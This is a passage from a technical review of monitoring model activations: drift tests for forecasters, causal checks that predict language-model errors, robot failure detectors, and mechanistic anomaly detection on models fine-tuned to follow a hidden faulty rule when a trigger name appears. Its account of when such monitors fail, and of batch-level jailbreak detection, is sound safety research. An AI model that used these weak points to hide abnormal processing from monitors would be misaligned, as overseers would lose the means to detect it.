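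The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, suits this task. It adds up evidence for a shift and never lets the total fall below zero, so a long quiet period can't hide a later change. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives the standard form:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + log[g(x_t) / f(x_t)]), with W_0 = 0

Here f(x_t) is the probability of observation x_t before the shift, and g(x_t) is its probability after it. The test raises an alarm when W passes a threshold.

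Suppose the feature fires on 2% of windows before a shift and on 5% after it. A window on which it fires adds log(0.05/0.02) = 0.916 to the total, and a silent window subtracts log(0.98/0.95) = 0.031. After the shift, the average gain per window is

0.05 × 0.916 − 0.95 × 0.031 ≈ 0.016

With a threshold of 5, the alarm therefore takes about 300 windows to go off after the shift. Before the shift, the average step is downwards, so W stays near zero most of the time, and false alarms would be more than 10,000 windows apart on average. Operators who can tolerate more or fewer false alarms would choose a different threshold.

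These figures assume that the windows are independent. If each window holds 512 hourly readings, collecting 300 windows that don't overlap takes more than 17 years. Using many sensors could be much faster, but only if the same storm or public holiday doesn't affect them all.

Most forecasters instead move their window forward one reading at a time. That yields 300 windows in 300 hours, but neighbouring windows contain nearly the same data. One ordinary jump appears in hundreds of consecutive windows, and six firings in a row are enough to push W past 5, so the monitor would raise a false alarm after almost every routine jump.

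An experiment in *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) shows how badly dependence between observations can disrupt a sequential test. The paper studies models that adapt during use and monitor their own data stream to decide when to adapt. In one setup, a standard test crossed its alarm threshold before the real change in all 180 runs, so the first alarm carried no information about the change. Adjustments that removed the false alarms also made the monitor largely unresponsive to the real change.

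Monitoring many features at once could detect a shift sooner, since a shift might change several firing rates together. *Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing* (2025) does something similar with ordinary hidden activations, testing whether their distribution still matches a reference. However, it uses handwritten digits with artificial drift, not time series. The paper also mentions a common problem with such tests, that even trivial differences become statistically significant in large samples.

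### Forecast errors and raw data as baselines

Forecasting has a baseline for monitoring that image classification usually lacks, because the true values can be observed later without labeling. An operator who forecasts traffic an hour ahead can measure the error an hour later. The paper on autonomous vehicles applies CUSUM directly to such prediction errors. An activation monitor would be worth adding only if it gave an earlier warning than error monitoring or detected something that error monitoring misses. With a delay of 300 windows, an earlier warning is unlikely unless the errors are very noisy or the forecast is for a time far ahead.

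Forecast errors miss some shifts. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that a foundation model can adapt to abnormal behaviour within a single window, after which its error stays low even well into a long anomaly. The error therefore marks only the start of the anomaly. A level-shift feature has much the same weakness, because it stops activating once the jump has left the window.

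Comparing activations with a stored reference could avoid this problem, at least for changes that rescaling does not remove. *THEMIS* (2025) passes activations from the encoder of an unmodified Chronos model to an outlier detector. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations of Time Series Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection* (2025) finds anomalies using a memory bank of activations from intermediate layers. Both methods are closer to the distance scores used on images than to a monitor built on one feature, and they could in principle flag the steadily running factory.

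Results for this approach are mixed. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* reports a negative result with TimesFM and contrasts it with an earlier study that reported strong performance for a detector built on Chronos. In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) found that most out-of-distribution detectors performed poorly on time series, although those that model a network's deep features looked more promising.

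Changepoint tests on the raw series are a stronger alternative to a level-shift feature because they can react quickly. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, and their mean jumps by one standard deviation, each new reading adds 0.5 to a CUSUM on average, so the total passes a threshold of 5 after about ten readings. The CUSUM detects a single jump, whereas a rise in the feature's firing rate indicates that jumps have become more frequent. But an operator could count the jumps that the raw-data test finds and run a second CUSUM on the count. A Chronos feature would have to outperform that method to justify the extra work.

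### Monitors built on learned features

No one appears to have published a test of whether the level-shift features in Chronos can detect a distribution shift. The closest experiments use networks trained to make change easier to detect.

De Ryck, De Vos and Bertrand (2020), in *Change Point Detection in Time Series Data using Autoencoders*, started from the problem that an ordinary autoencoder's features can vary a lot between neighbouring windows even when nothing has changed. They split the code into a part s that should stay constant between changepoints and a part that may vary freely, and trained the network to minimise

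Σ_t (‖y_t − ŷ_t‖ + λ‖s_t − s_{t−1}‖)

where y_t is a window, ŷ_t its reconstruction and λ the weight of the stability penalty. A changepoint then shows up as a large difference between s before and after it. The method needs some readings from after the candidate moment, so it suits recorded data better than an immediate alarm.

The researchers compared their method with others on seven datasets. They used an area-under-the-curve score based on the share of alarms that were false, so the figures are not AUROCs. Their method averaged 0.77, and a likelihood-ratio test on the raw series averaged 0.71. An earlier autoencoder without the stability penalty averaged 0.22, though it also differed from their autoencoder in other ways. The likelihood-ratio test did very well on simulated data that matched its assumptions. For example, it scored 1.00 against their method's 0.74 when the correlation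 between successive values changed. On measurements from a drilled well, it scored 0.21 against their method's 0.77.

How the methods turned scores into alarms mattered even more than the choice of features. Smoothing the scores and keeping only peaks that stood out from their surroundings raised the new method's average from 0.40 to 0.79 and the likelihood-ratio test's from 0.42 to 0.71. A comparison between a learned feature and a raw-data test is therefore fair only if it processes both sets of scores the same way.

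The nearest thing to a working monitor inside a forecaster is a drought warning system. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Coupling Precipitation Forecasting and Early Warning with Reverse-Martingale Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a small recurrent network, which updates an activation h_t, called its hidden state, after each day's weather. They trained a second, very small network g to reconstruct yesterday's state from today's, and added a penalty to the forecaster's training that made this easier. The warning signal is the reconstruction error:

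d_t = ‖h_{t−1} − g(h_t)‖

In a drought, the weather becomes more repetitive and the error tends to fall, so the monitor runs a CUSUM on downward departures. An alarm that responded only to unusually large errors would miss the drought. Unlike a level-shift feature, this monitor compares the signal with its behaviour in a reference period without droughts, so it measures departure from normal data. The researchers set the threshold to give about one false alarm a year.

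The baseline for the hidden-state monitor was a CUSUM on total rainfall over the previous 90 days, a stand-in for a standard drought index. In one historical drought per region, the monitor's median lead was 140 days in Texas, 50 in Germany and 13 in Turkey, but in Taiwan it was 17 days late. The network forecast rain about as well as one trained without the penalty.

Part of this lead may come from the baseline, since a 90-day total reacts slowly. When the researchers compared the hidden-state monitor with a 15-day total for the onset of Taiwan's spring rains, the monitor was typically two days late. In simulations with a known start date, it detected 92% of droughts, compared with 83% for the 90-day total, but had more false alarms. For sudden heavy rain, a CUSUM on rainfall detected 95% of events, typically within about three days, while the hidden-state monitor detected only 14%. Foo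 and Chang conclude that their signal helps when a drought develops before the rainfall deficit has built up. They did not compare it with a CUSUM on daily rainfall in the real droughts. They also did not test it on a network trained without the penalty, which is what an operator reusing an existing forecaster would have.

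## Do the features a model relies on predict when it will fail?

Ablations suggest that Chronos uses some of its level-shift features, but a feature can affect the forecast and still be a poor detector of distribution shift. Whether the model uses a feature may matter more for predicting errors. A probe trained on a model's past errors can pick up any property that happened to accompany them, and that correlation may not hold when the inputs change. A feature is causal if altering it changes the output in the way the task predicts. Its relationship to the answer should hold as long as the model solves the task the same way.

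Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on language models in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. Studies of robots also cover physical failures and entirely new tasks, but rarely check whether the robot's network uses the features the monitor reads.

### Locating the variable

Huang and colleagues start from a short description of how a network might solve a task. In their simplest task, the prompt is a sentence such as "Emma and Jack were working at the school. Jack decided to give a book to", and the model has to output the name that appears only once. The description has one intermediate variable, the position of that name. Here the position is "first", so the model should output "Emma".

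To find where the network stores the position, the researchers use an existing method called distributed alignment search. It looks for a subspace of activation space that carries the variable and nothing else. Let h_base and h_source be activations from the same layer for two different prompts, and let the rows of Q be perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace. The method builds a mixed activation:

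h_new = (I − QᵀQ) h_base + QᵀQ h_source

The part inside the subspace comes from the source prompt and the rest from the base prompt. For example, if the subspace were the first axis of a two-number activation, transplanting from a source activation of (−2, 5) into a base activation of (3, 1) would give (−2, 1).

The network then finishes its computation from h_new. Suppose the source prompt is about Noah and Lily, and the answer is Lily, the second name. If the subspace encodes the answer's position, the transplant should make the model complete the sentence about Emma and Jack with "Jack". Training adjusts Q on 10,000 pairs of correctly answered prompts to make such answers as likely as possible. For this task, the best subspace had 256 dimensions and was in layers 9 to 12, at the second mention of the repeated name.

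### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Counterfactual simulation turns the same transplant into a runtime check. Suppose a new prompt is the first to contain Chinese names, and the model answers with the second name. The monitor copies the position subspace from this prompt into ten prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the model computed "second" in its usual way, it should now answer each of the ten with that prompt's second name. The score is the share of the ten where it does, so ten out of ten suggests that the answer to the new prompt is correct, while five out of ten suggests an error.

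In symbols, V is the variable, B is everything else in the activation and Y is the output. The method estimates how reliably V alone determines the output by averaging over many values of B:

P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)]

The monitor can derive the expected position from the new prompt or from the model's answer. Deriving it from the prompt requires solving the task another way, which would make the monitor unnecessary, so a deployed version would have to use the answer. It could then catch an answer that doesn't follow from the transplanted variable, but it would miss a wrong answer that follows from a wrong position.

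Value probing takes less compute because it avoids the transplants. It fits a linear classifier that reads the variable's value from the subspace, and the score is the probability of the most likely value. If the classifier assigns 98% to "first", the monitor accepts the answer. If it assigns 55% to "first" and 45% to "second", the activation lies near the boundary between the two, and the monitor raises an alarm. But the score can rise as an activation moves away from the boundary, so an activation unlike any verified one may still get a high score.

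### Results on ten shifts

The main experiments used the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. Besides the name task, the model had to judge whether a price fell within a range, name the country of a city, answer multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and obey an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. Each task had two shifts that lowered accuracy but left the correct method of solving it unchanged. In the name task, for example, accuracy fell from 98% to 83% with Chinese names and to 71% with a reworded prompt.

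On familiar prompts, counterfactual simulation had no consistent advantage. A linear probe on the last prompt token, trained on right and wrong answers, outperformed it on the price task (AUROC 0.955 against 0.907) and the Harry Potter task (0.940 against 0.919), and the model's confidence in its output outperformed it on MMLU.

Under shift, counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of 10 cases, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The table gives six of the ten shifts. For each shift, the confidence column shows the best of four variants, and the simulation column shows the better of two.

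| Shift | Confidence | Probe on last prompt token | Probe on causal subspace | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Prices: another currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Cities: prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities: examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
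| MMLU: a distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

With Chinese names, moving the probe from the last token to the causal subspace raised the AUROC from 0.607 to 0.806, and replacing the probe with transplants raised it to 0.997. Transplants probably perform better because they apply the model's own later layers, while a probe learns its decision rule from errors on familiar prompts. In the MMLU and Harry Potter tasks, the causal subspace lies at the last prompt token, so the two probes score almost the same.

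In the city task, a worse shift also lowered the score for confidence but not for counterfactual simulation. The prompt contained two solved examples, both from one country. With examples from Vietnam, accuracy barely changed (90% to 89%), and both confidence and counterfactual simulation scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score fell to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

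These AUROCs come from test sets in which the model was wrong half the time. At its usual accuracy, which was above 90% in several settings, a larger share of alarms would be false.

The method is hard to use mainly because someone must already know how the model solves the task. Huang and colleagues took all five of their descriptions of how models solve tasks from earlier interpretability research. In MMLU, questions about law and algebra share little beyond their multiple-choice format, so the description covers only how the model selects an option, and the method improves only slightly on using the model's confidence. The method also takes a lot of compute. Checking an answer of N tokens against K verified prompts takes about N × K forward passes, whereas producing the answer takes N. Huang and colleagues did not run the method on a 70-billion-parameter model for this reason. Value probing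 requires no generation, but it was rarely competitive.

### Failure detectors for robots

Nobody has fully explained how a network moves a robot arm, so robot monitors usually learn from examples of success and failure. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs the robot's next movements. VLAs often encounter new tasks, so novelty is an especially poor predictor of failure.

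Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, trained a detector on a VLA's last-layer activations from both successful and failed attempts. It needs only one label per attempt, not the moment of failure. In one version, a small network g scores the activation e at every step, a sigmoid function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and the detector adds these numbers up:

s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

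The alarm threshold varies during an attempt. The researchers set it from successful attempts using conformal prediction, which limits the share of successful attempts that raise a false alarm. This limit is guaranteed only if new attempts are statistically similar to the calibration attempts, so it may not hold on a new task.

Across four combinations of model and simulator, SAFE's AUROC averaged 0.81 on tasks it had trained on and 0.78 on unseen tasks. A Mahalanobis score that compared each activation with past successes and past failures fell from 0.80 on the familiar tasks to 0.67 on the unseen ones. In two of the four combinations, methods that sampled several possible movements and compared them did slightly better than SAFE on unseen tasks. But sampling ten movements made one VLA 2.2 times slower, while SAFE added less than a millisecond per step.

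### Early warnings from OpenVLA

A detector might also predict when an attempt is about to fail. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion parameters, on five simulated tasks. They covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut the success rate from 57% to 17% over 100 attempts. They then tested whether a logistic probe could distinguish the last 15 steps before each failure from the other steps of the failed attempts.

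At layer 16, the probe had an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much the model's actions changed when the image changed slightly had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing. But the probe's AUPRC was only 0.352, so averaged over thresholds, only about a third of the steps it flagged would come just before a failure. That is still roughly ten times better than monitors with almost no skill, which had an AUPRC of about 0.035 because such steps are rare, probably about 3% of the total.

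The researchers also applied the probe without retraining to attempts with camera jitter, which shifts the image, and the AUROC fell to 0.689. This is weak evidence that the probe had learned to detect more than a black rectangle, although it may have been detecting image quality in general. A third shift, in colour, caused no failures in 100 attempts. This is hard to reconcile with the 43 failures on unaltered images and suggests that the runs differed in some unexplained way.

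On unaltered images, the monitor raised 3.32 warnings per attempt, partly because of how the researchers set the threshold. They placed it at the 95th percentile of scores from the same run, so about 5% of steps had to exceed it however good the probe was. Each warning lasted three steps and warnings covered 2.63% of the run, which implies attempts of roughly 380 steps with about 19 above the threshold. Some warnings may also have been correct, since the model often failed on unaltered images. A threshold based on whole attempts, as in SAFE, would control false alarms more directly.

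The high AUROC comes from a test in which the probe's training and evaluation attempts shared their tasks, random seed and resets. A reset places the robot and every object in a stored starting position. The evaluation attempts could closely repeat the training attempts, so the probe could have learned to recognise particular layouts and when those attempts would fail. Keeping all the steps of an attempt on one side of the split would not solve this, because a second run can recreate the same attempt.

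The probe may also have measured elapsed time. When no specific mistake triggered the failure detector, the researchers recorded the failure at the time limit, so the last steps of those attempts were positive by definition. Mahato and Ren therefore describe their result as retrospective separability, meaning that the probe can separate the steps of recorded failures. Showing that it can warn of new failures would require tests with new starting positions and seeds.

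### Tests on new attempts and tasks

Several 2026 studies do use separate attempts for testing. In *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe estimates how much of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. It trains only on successful attempts. At step t, the monitor compares the estimate p_t with what would be normal for that time:

s_t = p_t − (1 − t/T)

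T is the average length of a successful attempt. If T is 200 steps, a quarter of the task should remain at step 150. If the probe estimates that 60% remains, the score is 0.35, which means the robot is well behind schedule.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested monitors on 600 simulated attempts by π0.5, another VLA, at six tasks. In a second test, they trained each monitor on three tasks and tested how well it detected failures on the other three. π0.5 had trained on all six, so those three were new only to the monitor. The table shows the AUROC for telling failed attempts from successful ones.

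| Monitor | What it measures | All tasks | Tasks new to the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | Progress, from activations | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| SAFE | Similarity to past failures, from activations | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| logpZO | Novelty of the activations | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| RND-OE | Novelty of the camera image | 0.874 | 0.661 |
| ACE | Uncertainty in the actions | 0.793 | 0.843 |

On familiar tasks, novelty in the activations predicted failure about as well as progress did. On new tasks, both novelty scores lost most of their predictive value because successful attempts also looked new.

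The progress score rises with t regardless of what the probe estimates, and failed attempts usually run until the time limit, so part of its high AUROC may reflect how long an attempt lasted. The same could be true of SAFE's running total. Duration is unlikely to explain everything, because the progress formula scored only 0.61 when applied to activations from a model that judges robot videos.

The progress probe also did best on a real robot arm, with an AUROC of 0.81 for detecting failure at each moment on new tasks, against 0.69 for logpZO and 0.60 for SAFE. Each task had only 20 attempts, and some results look unstable. On a coffee-bean pouring task, for example, the probe scored 0.26 when its training included the task and 0.84 when it did not.

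Predicting failure may not require activations. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses only the planned movements and the task description. VLAs often plan several steps ahead and then revise the plan. The detector measures how much two successive plans differ where they overlap, and how large the planned movements are. A quarter of the way through attempts at new tasks, its AUROC averaged 0.74 over four combinations of model and simulator, compared with 0.65 for SAFE. *ActProbe* suggests that activations mix the appearance of the scene with the robot's behaviour, so a probe trained on a few tasks partly learns what those tasks look like.

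A monitor can also combine both kinds of signal. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines a novelty score on last-layer activations with a measure of disagreement between successive plans, because some failures involve inconsistent movements in scenes that look normal.

### Does causal use improve a robot monitor?

None of these robot monitors tests whether the VLA uses the features the monitor reads, but Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) did test some features in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They trained sparse autoencoders on three VLAs and named a feature, for example "gripper closing next", only if the name was accurate at least 90% of the time the feature was active. They then tested the names on new attempts. For features that represent an upcoming movement, they also fixed the activation at 1.5 times its highest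 recorded value and watched what the simulated arm did.

With OpenVLA, raising the feature for movement in a given direction moved the arm in that direction for 12 of 14 kinds of movement. The share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while random changes of the same strength had little effect. With π0.5, the arm moved along the correct axis but in the opposite direction. Raising the feature for one direction cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%.

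The failure monitor tracked how long each named feature stayed active and how often it switched on and off. On new attempts by π0.5 in simulation, its AUROC was 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a monitor that used the whole activation. It raised false alarms on 3% of successful attempts instead of 6%, and its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began instead of 25. A simple rule based on how long the attempt had lasted raised alarms much later, so the monitor was not just measuring time. With OpenVLA, the named-feature and whole-activation monitors performed about equally well.

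On a real robot arm, the monitor's AUROC was 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another, and both margins of error included chance. The operator had stopped attempts about two seconds after they went wrong, so there was little failure to detect.

These experiments do not show that monitoring the features a model relies on improved detection. The monitor included many features whose effect on the arm nobody had tested, and the researchers didn't compare it with one limited to features known to affect the arm. The π0.5 result suggests that a feature can help predict failure even when changing it moves the arm in the opposite direction to the one its name describes. The names make alarms easier to interpret, but the written diagnoses identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases.

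### When causal use helps

The language-model experiments suggest that a causal feature makes a better monitor when a shift breaks the accidental correlations an ordinary probe has learned but leaves the model's method for solving the task intact. The feature also has to come at a point in the computation where errors become visible. Huang, Tao and colleagues found that some subspaces in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly, probably because the model computes those variables equally well whether or not its answer is right. For example, it can represent both names correctly and still output the wrong one.

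Researchers can sometimes predict a model's behaviour under shift without causal tests. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to judge whether parentheses were balanced, using examples that fitted more than one rule. Observing the models' attention patterns was enough to predict how they would behave on new inputs.

Access to activations doesn't guarantee better predictions either. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic asked AI agents to judge whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than an agent that had only the transcript. The tools did not perform the kind of transplant used in counterfactual simulation, so we don't know whether that would have helped.

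A causal feature that predicts errors well can still be a poor novelty detector, because a model may answer correctly on shifted inputs. Fog is hard to detect from a classifier's confidence for the same reason, if the classifier copes with it. The model answered 83% of the prompts with Chinese names correctly, though all of them were shifted. A perfect error monitor would flag the other 17%, along with the 2% of familiar prompts that the model gets wrong. It would have an AUROC of only 0.575 at telling shifted prompts from familiar ones. An operator could still notice the shift because alarms per thousand prompts would rise from about 20 on familiar prompts to 170 on shifted ones. A shift that leaves accuracy unchanged would not raise the alarm rate, so an operator would need a separate novelty detector to catch it.

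## Can activations show that a language model is processing an input abnormally?

Counterfactual simulation predicts errors well, but it requires knowing how the model solves the task. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) doesn't require this knowledge and only compares how the model processes a new input with how it processes a trusted set. On language models, simple versions of MAD have worked almost perfectly on some tasks and no better than guessing on others.

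### The normal reason for an output

Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model has but does not output.

Christiano gives the example of a model that predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show over the next hour. The cameras usually show a diamond because it is still there, but they would show the same picture if a thief left a fake or tampered with them. Someone who looks only at the predicted pictures can't tell these cases apart. Christiano suggests collecting situations in which the diamond really stayed in place, finding the explanation for the model's predictions in those situations, and testing whether the same explanation holds for a new prediction. The explanation doesn't hold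 if the model predicts a picture of a diamond because it predicts that a convincing fake will be there.

In general terms, let f(x) measure some property of the model's output, with an average of E[f] over the trusted set. For a new input x*, MAD asks how much of the deviation

f(x*) − E[f]

the normal reasons account for. The input itself need not look unusual.

Christiano acknowledges that the proposal lacks an adequate definition of "explanation". Most experiments instead fit a statistical description to the model's activations on the trusted set and flag outliers, much as the image detectors do. This can work only if abnormal processing changes the activations more than harmless differences between inputs do.

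### Models with two ways of answering

Testing MAD requires a model known to produce its answers in two different ways. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and by a faulty rule when it mentioned "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so it gives 36 for 12 + 14. The faulty rules sometimes give the right answer.

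The trusted set contained only Alice prompts, from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set contained both Alice and Bob prompts, from the hardest quarter. The researchers also replaced "Alice" and "Bob" with 16 names each, and no name in the trusted set appeared in the test set. A good detector therefore had to ignore the harmless changes in difficulty and names and respond only to the switch from the correct rule to the faulty one. AUROC measures how well a detector ranked Bob prompts above Alice prompts.

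An online detector learns from the trusted set alone and scores each new prompt as it arrives. An offline detector also receives the whole unlabeled test set before it scores anything. Operators need online detection if the first anomaly could do serious harm. Offline detection is enough if they can collect outputs and review them later.

### Features and scores

Johnston and colleagues tried several kinds of internal feature. The simplest was the raw activation from the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a language model reads and adds to.

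Attribution patching comes closer to the reason for an answer. It estimates how much each attention head, a component that moves information between words, affects the choice between "Yes" and "No". A direct test would replace a head's output a with its average ā and run the model again. Attribution patching approximates the result from a gradient:

effect ≈ ∇ₐ(z_yes − z_no) · (ā − a)

Here z_yes and z_no are the logits of the two answers. One backward pass gives the gradients for every head, so the method avoids hundreds of separate runs. The list of effects then replaces the activation.

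For Llama, the researchers also used sparse autoencoder (SAE) codes and normalising flows. A normalising flow is a reversible network that transforms activations so that ordinary ones follow a simple, known distribution, and activations that are improbable under it count as suspicious. Both the SAEs and the flows came from the original Llama, before the fine-tuning that taught it Bob's rules.

The main online scores were the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around an activation with the density around its neighbours. If a new activation lies 3 units from the nearest trusted ones, and those typically lie 1 unit from their own neighbours, its factor is about 3. An ordinary activation has a factor near 1. For SAE codes, the researchers also counted how many features a prompt activated that no trusted prompt had activated.

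### Results on ten tasks

The online Mahalanobis detector averaged an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. An offline score called quantum entropy averaged higher, at 0.936 and 0.791. The individual results behind these averages vary widely. In the table, the "all detectors" columns average over the methods, and the last two columns show individual detectors on Llama that combine scores from several layers.

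| Task | Mistral, all detectors | Llama, all detectors | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.491 | 0.538 |
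| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.541 | 0.789 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.517 | 0.622 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.571 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.365 | 0.386 |

Detection on Llama was nearly perfect for arithmetic and close to chance for almost every other task. On the last three tasks, Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was no anomaly to detect. The published averages for Llama nevertheless match the mean of all ten tasks, including these three. Without them, Mahalanobis averages 0.857 and quantum entropy 0.904.

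That correction does not explain the failures on populations and sentiment, where Llama did answer differently for Bob. The population task also shows that success on one model is weak evidence of success on another, since the average fell from 0.909 on Mistral to 0.494 on Llama. Llama was less confident than Mistral in Bob's answers, which might account for some of the difference, but its behaviour was still clearly abnormal. EleutherAI, the research group behind these experiments, called the Llama results discouraging in its second progress update and gave MAD a lower priority.

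The detectors did about as well when the two rules gave the same answer as when they gave different answers. For Mahalanobis on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.828 on questions where the rules agreed and 0.790 where they disagreed. When Bob's rule happens to give the right answer, checking the output cannot reveal that the model used it, and MAD is meant for such cases. But the similar scores could also mean that the detectors respond to the model's representation of who is speaking rather than to the faulty calculation. A real anomaly might not have such a clear internal marker.

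Two tasks contained a larger shift than the researchers had intended. On the science questions, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy examples and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. An online detector could easily flag the unfamiliar answer as an anomaly, which may explain the poor results on that task. The population task had a similar reversal, yet the best online detector on Mistral still reached 0.987. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's layer 16 activations for the population task, Alice and Bob prompts separated along the direction of greatest variation, while trusted and test prompts separated along the direction of second-greatest variation. A harmless shift and an anomaly can therefore change activations along different directions, but a distance score adds their effects together.

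### Why an early average of 0.95 fell

In the group's first experiments, detectors averaged 0.95 across all tasks and close to 0.99 on tasks where the model had learned a strong difference between the two characters. But every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every abnormal one contained "Bob", so a detector could do well just by detecting that "Alice" was missing.

The original method trained probes to predict the model's answer from each layer and looked for unusual combinations of predictions. The researchers expected varied names to make little difference, because a good probe should ignore the name, but EleutherAI found that performance dropped significantly. Johnston and colleagues made the same comparison using the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, and varied names made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition. The averages of 0.95 and 0.816 come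 from different detectors, so the drop between them doesn't isolate the effect of varied names.

What remained depended largely on how far apart the two kinds of prompt lay in activation space. The researchers measured this separation at each layer as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for the two types of prompt, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the test activations. No detector performed well when S was below 0.01, and few performed badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were a notable exception.

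A simplified calculation gives roughly the same range. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent, normally distributed numbers, each with a variance of one, and Alice's test prompts have the same average as the trusted set. The Mahalanobis distance then has an AUROC of about 0.63 when S = 0.01, because random variation in thousands of irrelevant directions hides the difference, and above 0.99 when S = 0.1. The calculation shows that a modest change in separation can greatly improve a detector, though the match in range may be partly luck, since real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

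Llama had less separation than Mistral, which fits its poorer results. However, an operator couldn't use S to predict whether a monitor will work, because computing S requires examples of the anomaly.

### Different methods, similar results

On Llama, SAE codes were no better than raw activations for detecting anomalies. Counting never-seen SAE features gave an average AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of these two methods had a correlation of 0.99, and those of Mahalanobis and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions.

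The correlations compare average performance, so they show that the methods succeed and fail on the same tasks, but not that they flag the same prompts. A high correlation is also easy to get when arithmetic tasks score near 1 and the others near 0.5. Still, the correlations give an operator little reason to expect that switching from activations to SAE codes would fix a failing monitor.

Normalising flows did not help either. Using the flow's own probabilities gave an average of 0.581, perhaps because fine-tuning had moved the activations away from the distribution the flow had learned. Applying the Mahalanobis distance to the transformed activations brought the average back to 0.737.

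Attribution patching was less correlated with the others. Its local outlier factor results had a correlation of 0.60 with those of the Mahalanobis distance on activations. It was worse on average but sometimes worked where activations failed. On Mistral, when the task was to judge whether one sentence followed from another, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attribution features and 0.513 with activations. On sentiment, attribution features scored 0.432, worse than chance. Averaging both kinds of score did not improve overall performance, and an operator would not know beforehand which one to trust.

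### Scoring many inputs together

Quantum entropy uses the variance of the whole test set, which an online detector lacks. It rescales the activations so that the trusted set has a variance of one in every direction, then gives extra weight to directions in which the test set varies more. Balachandran proved that a detector fitted only to normal data cannot learn the direction of a shift, but a batch with many similar anomalies can reveal it.

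The benefit depends on how common the anomalies are. Suppose each one moves an activation by three standard deviations in the same direction. If half the batch is anomalous, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 3² = 3.25

which is easy to notice. If one input in a hundred is anomalous, the variance rises only to about 1.09, which ordinary variation between batches could hide. Bob prompts were common in the test set and all followed one faulty rule, so the average of 0.936 on Mistral probably overstates what an operator would achieve with rare or varied anomalies.

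*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) addresses this dilution problem for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It tests whether the activations from a batch of prompts follow the same distribution as those from a reference set without attacks. On Llama 3 jailbreaks, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard tests of this kind. It also identifies the features that differ, which could help an investigator. Like any batch method, it can raise an alarm only after the model has received many of the prompts, so it can't be relied on to stop the first attack.

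### Perturbing the weights

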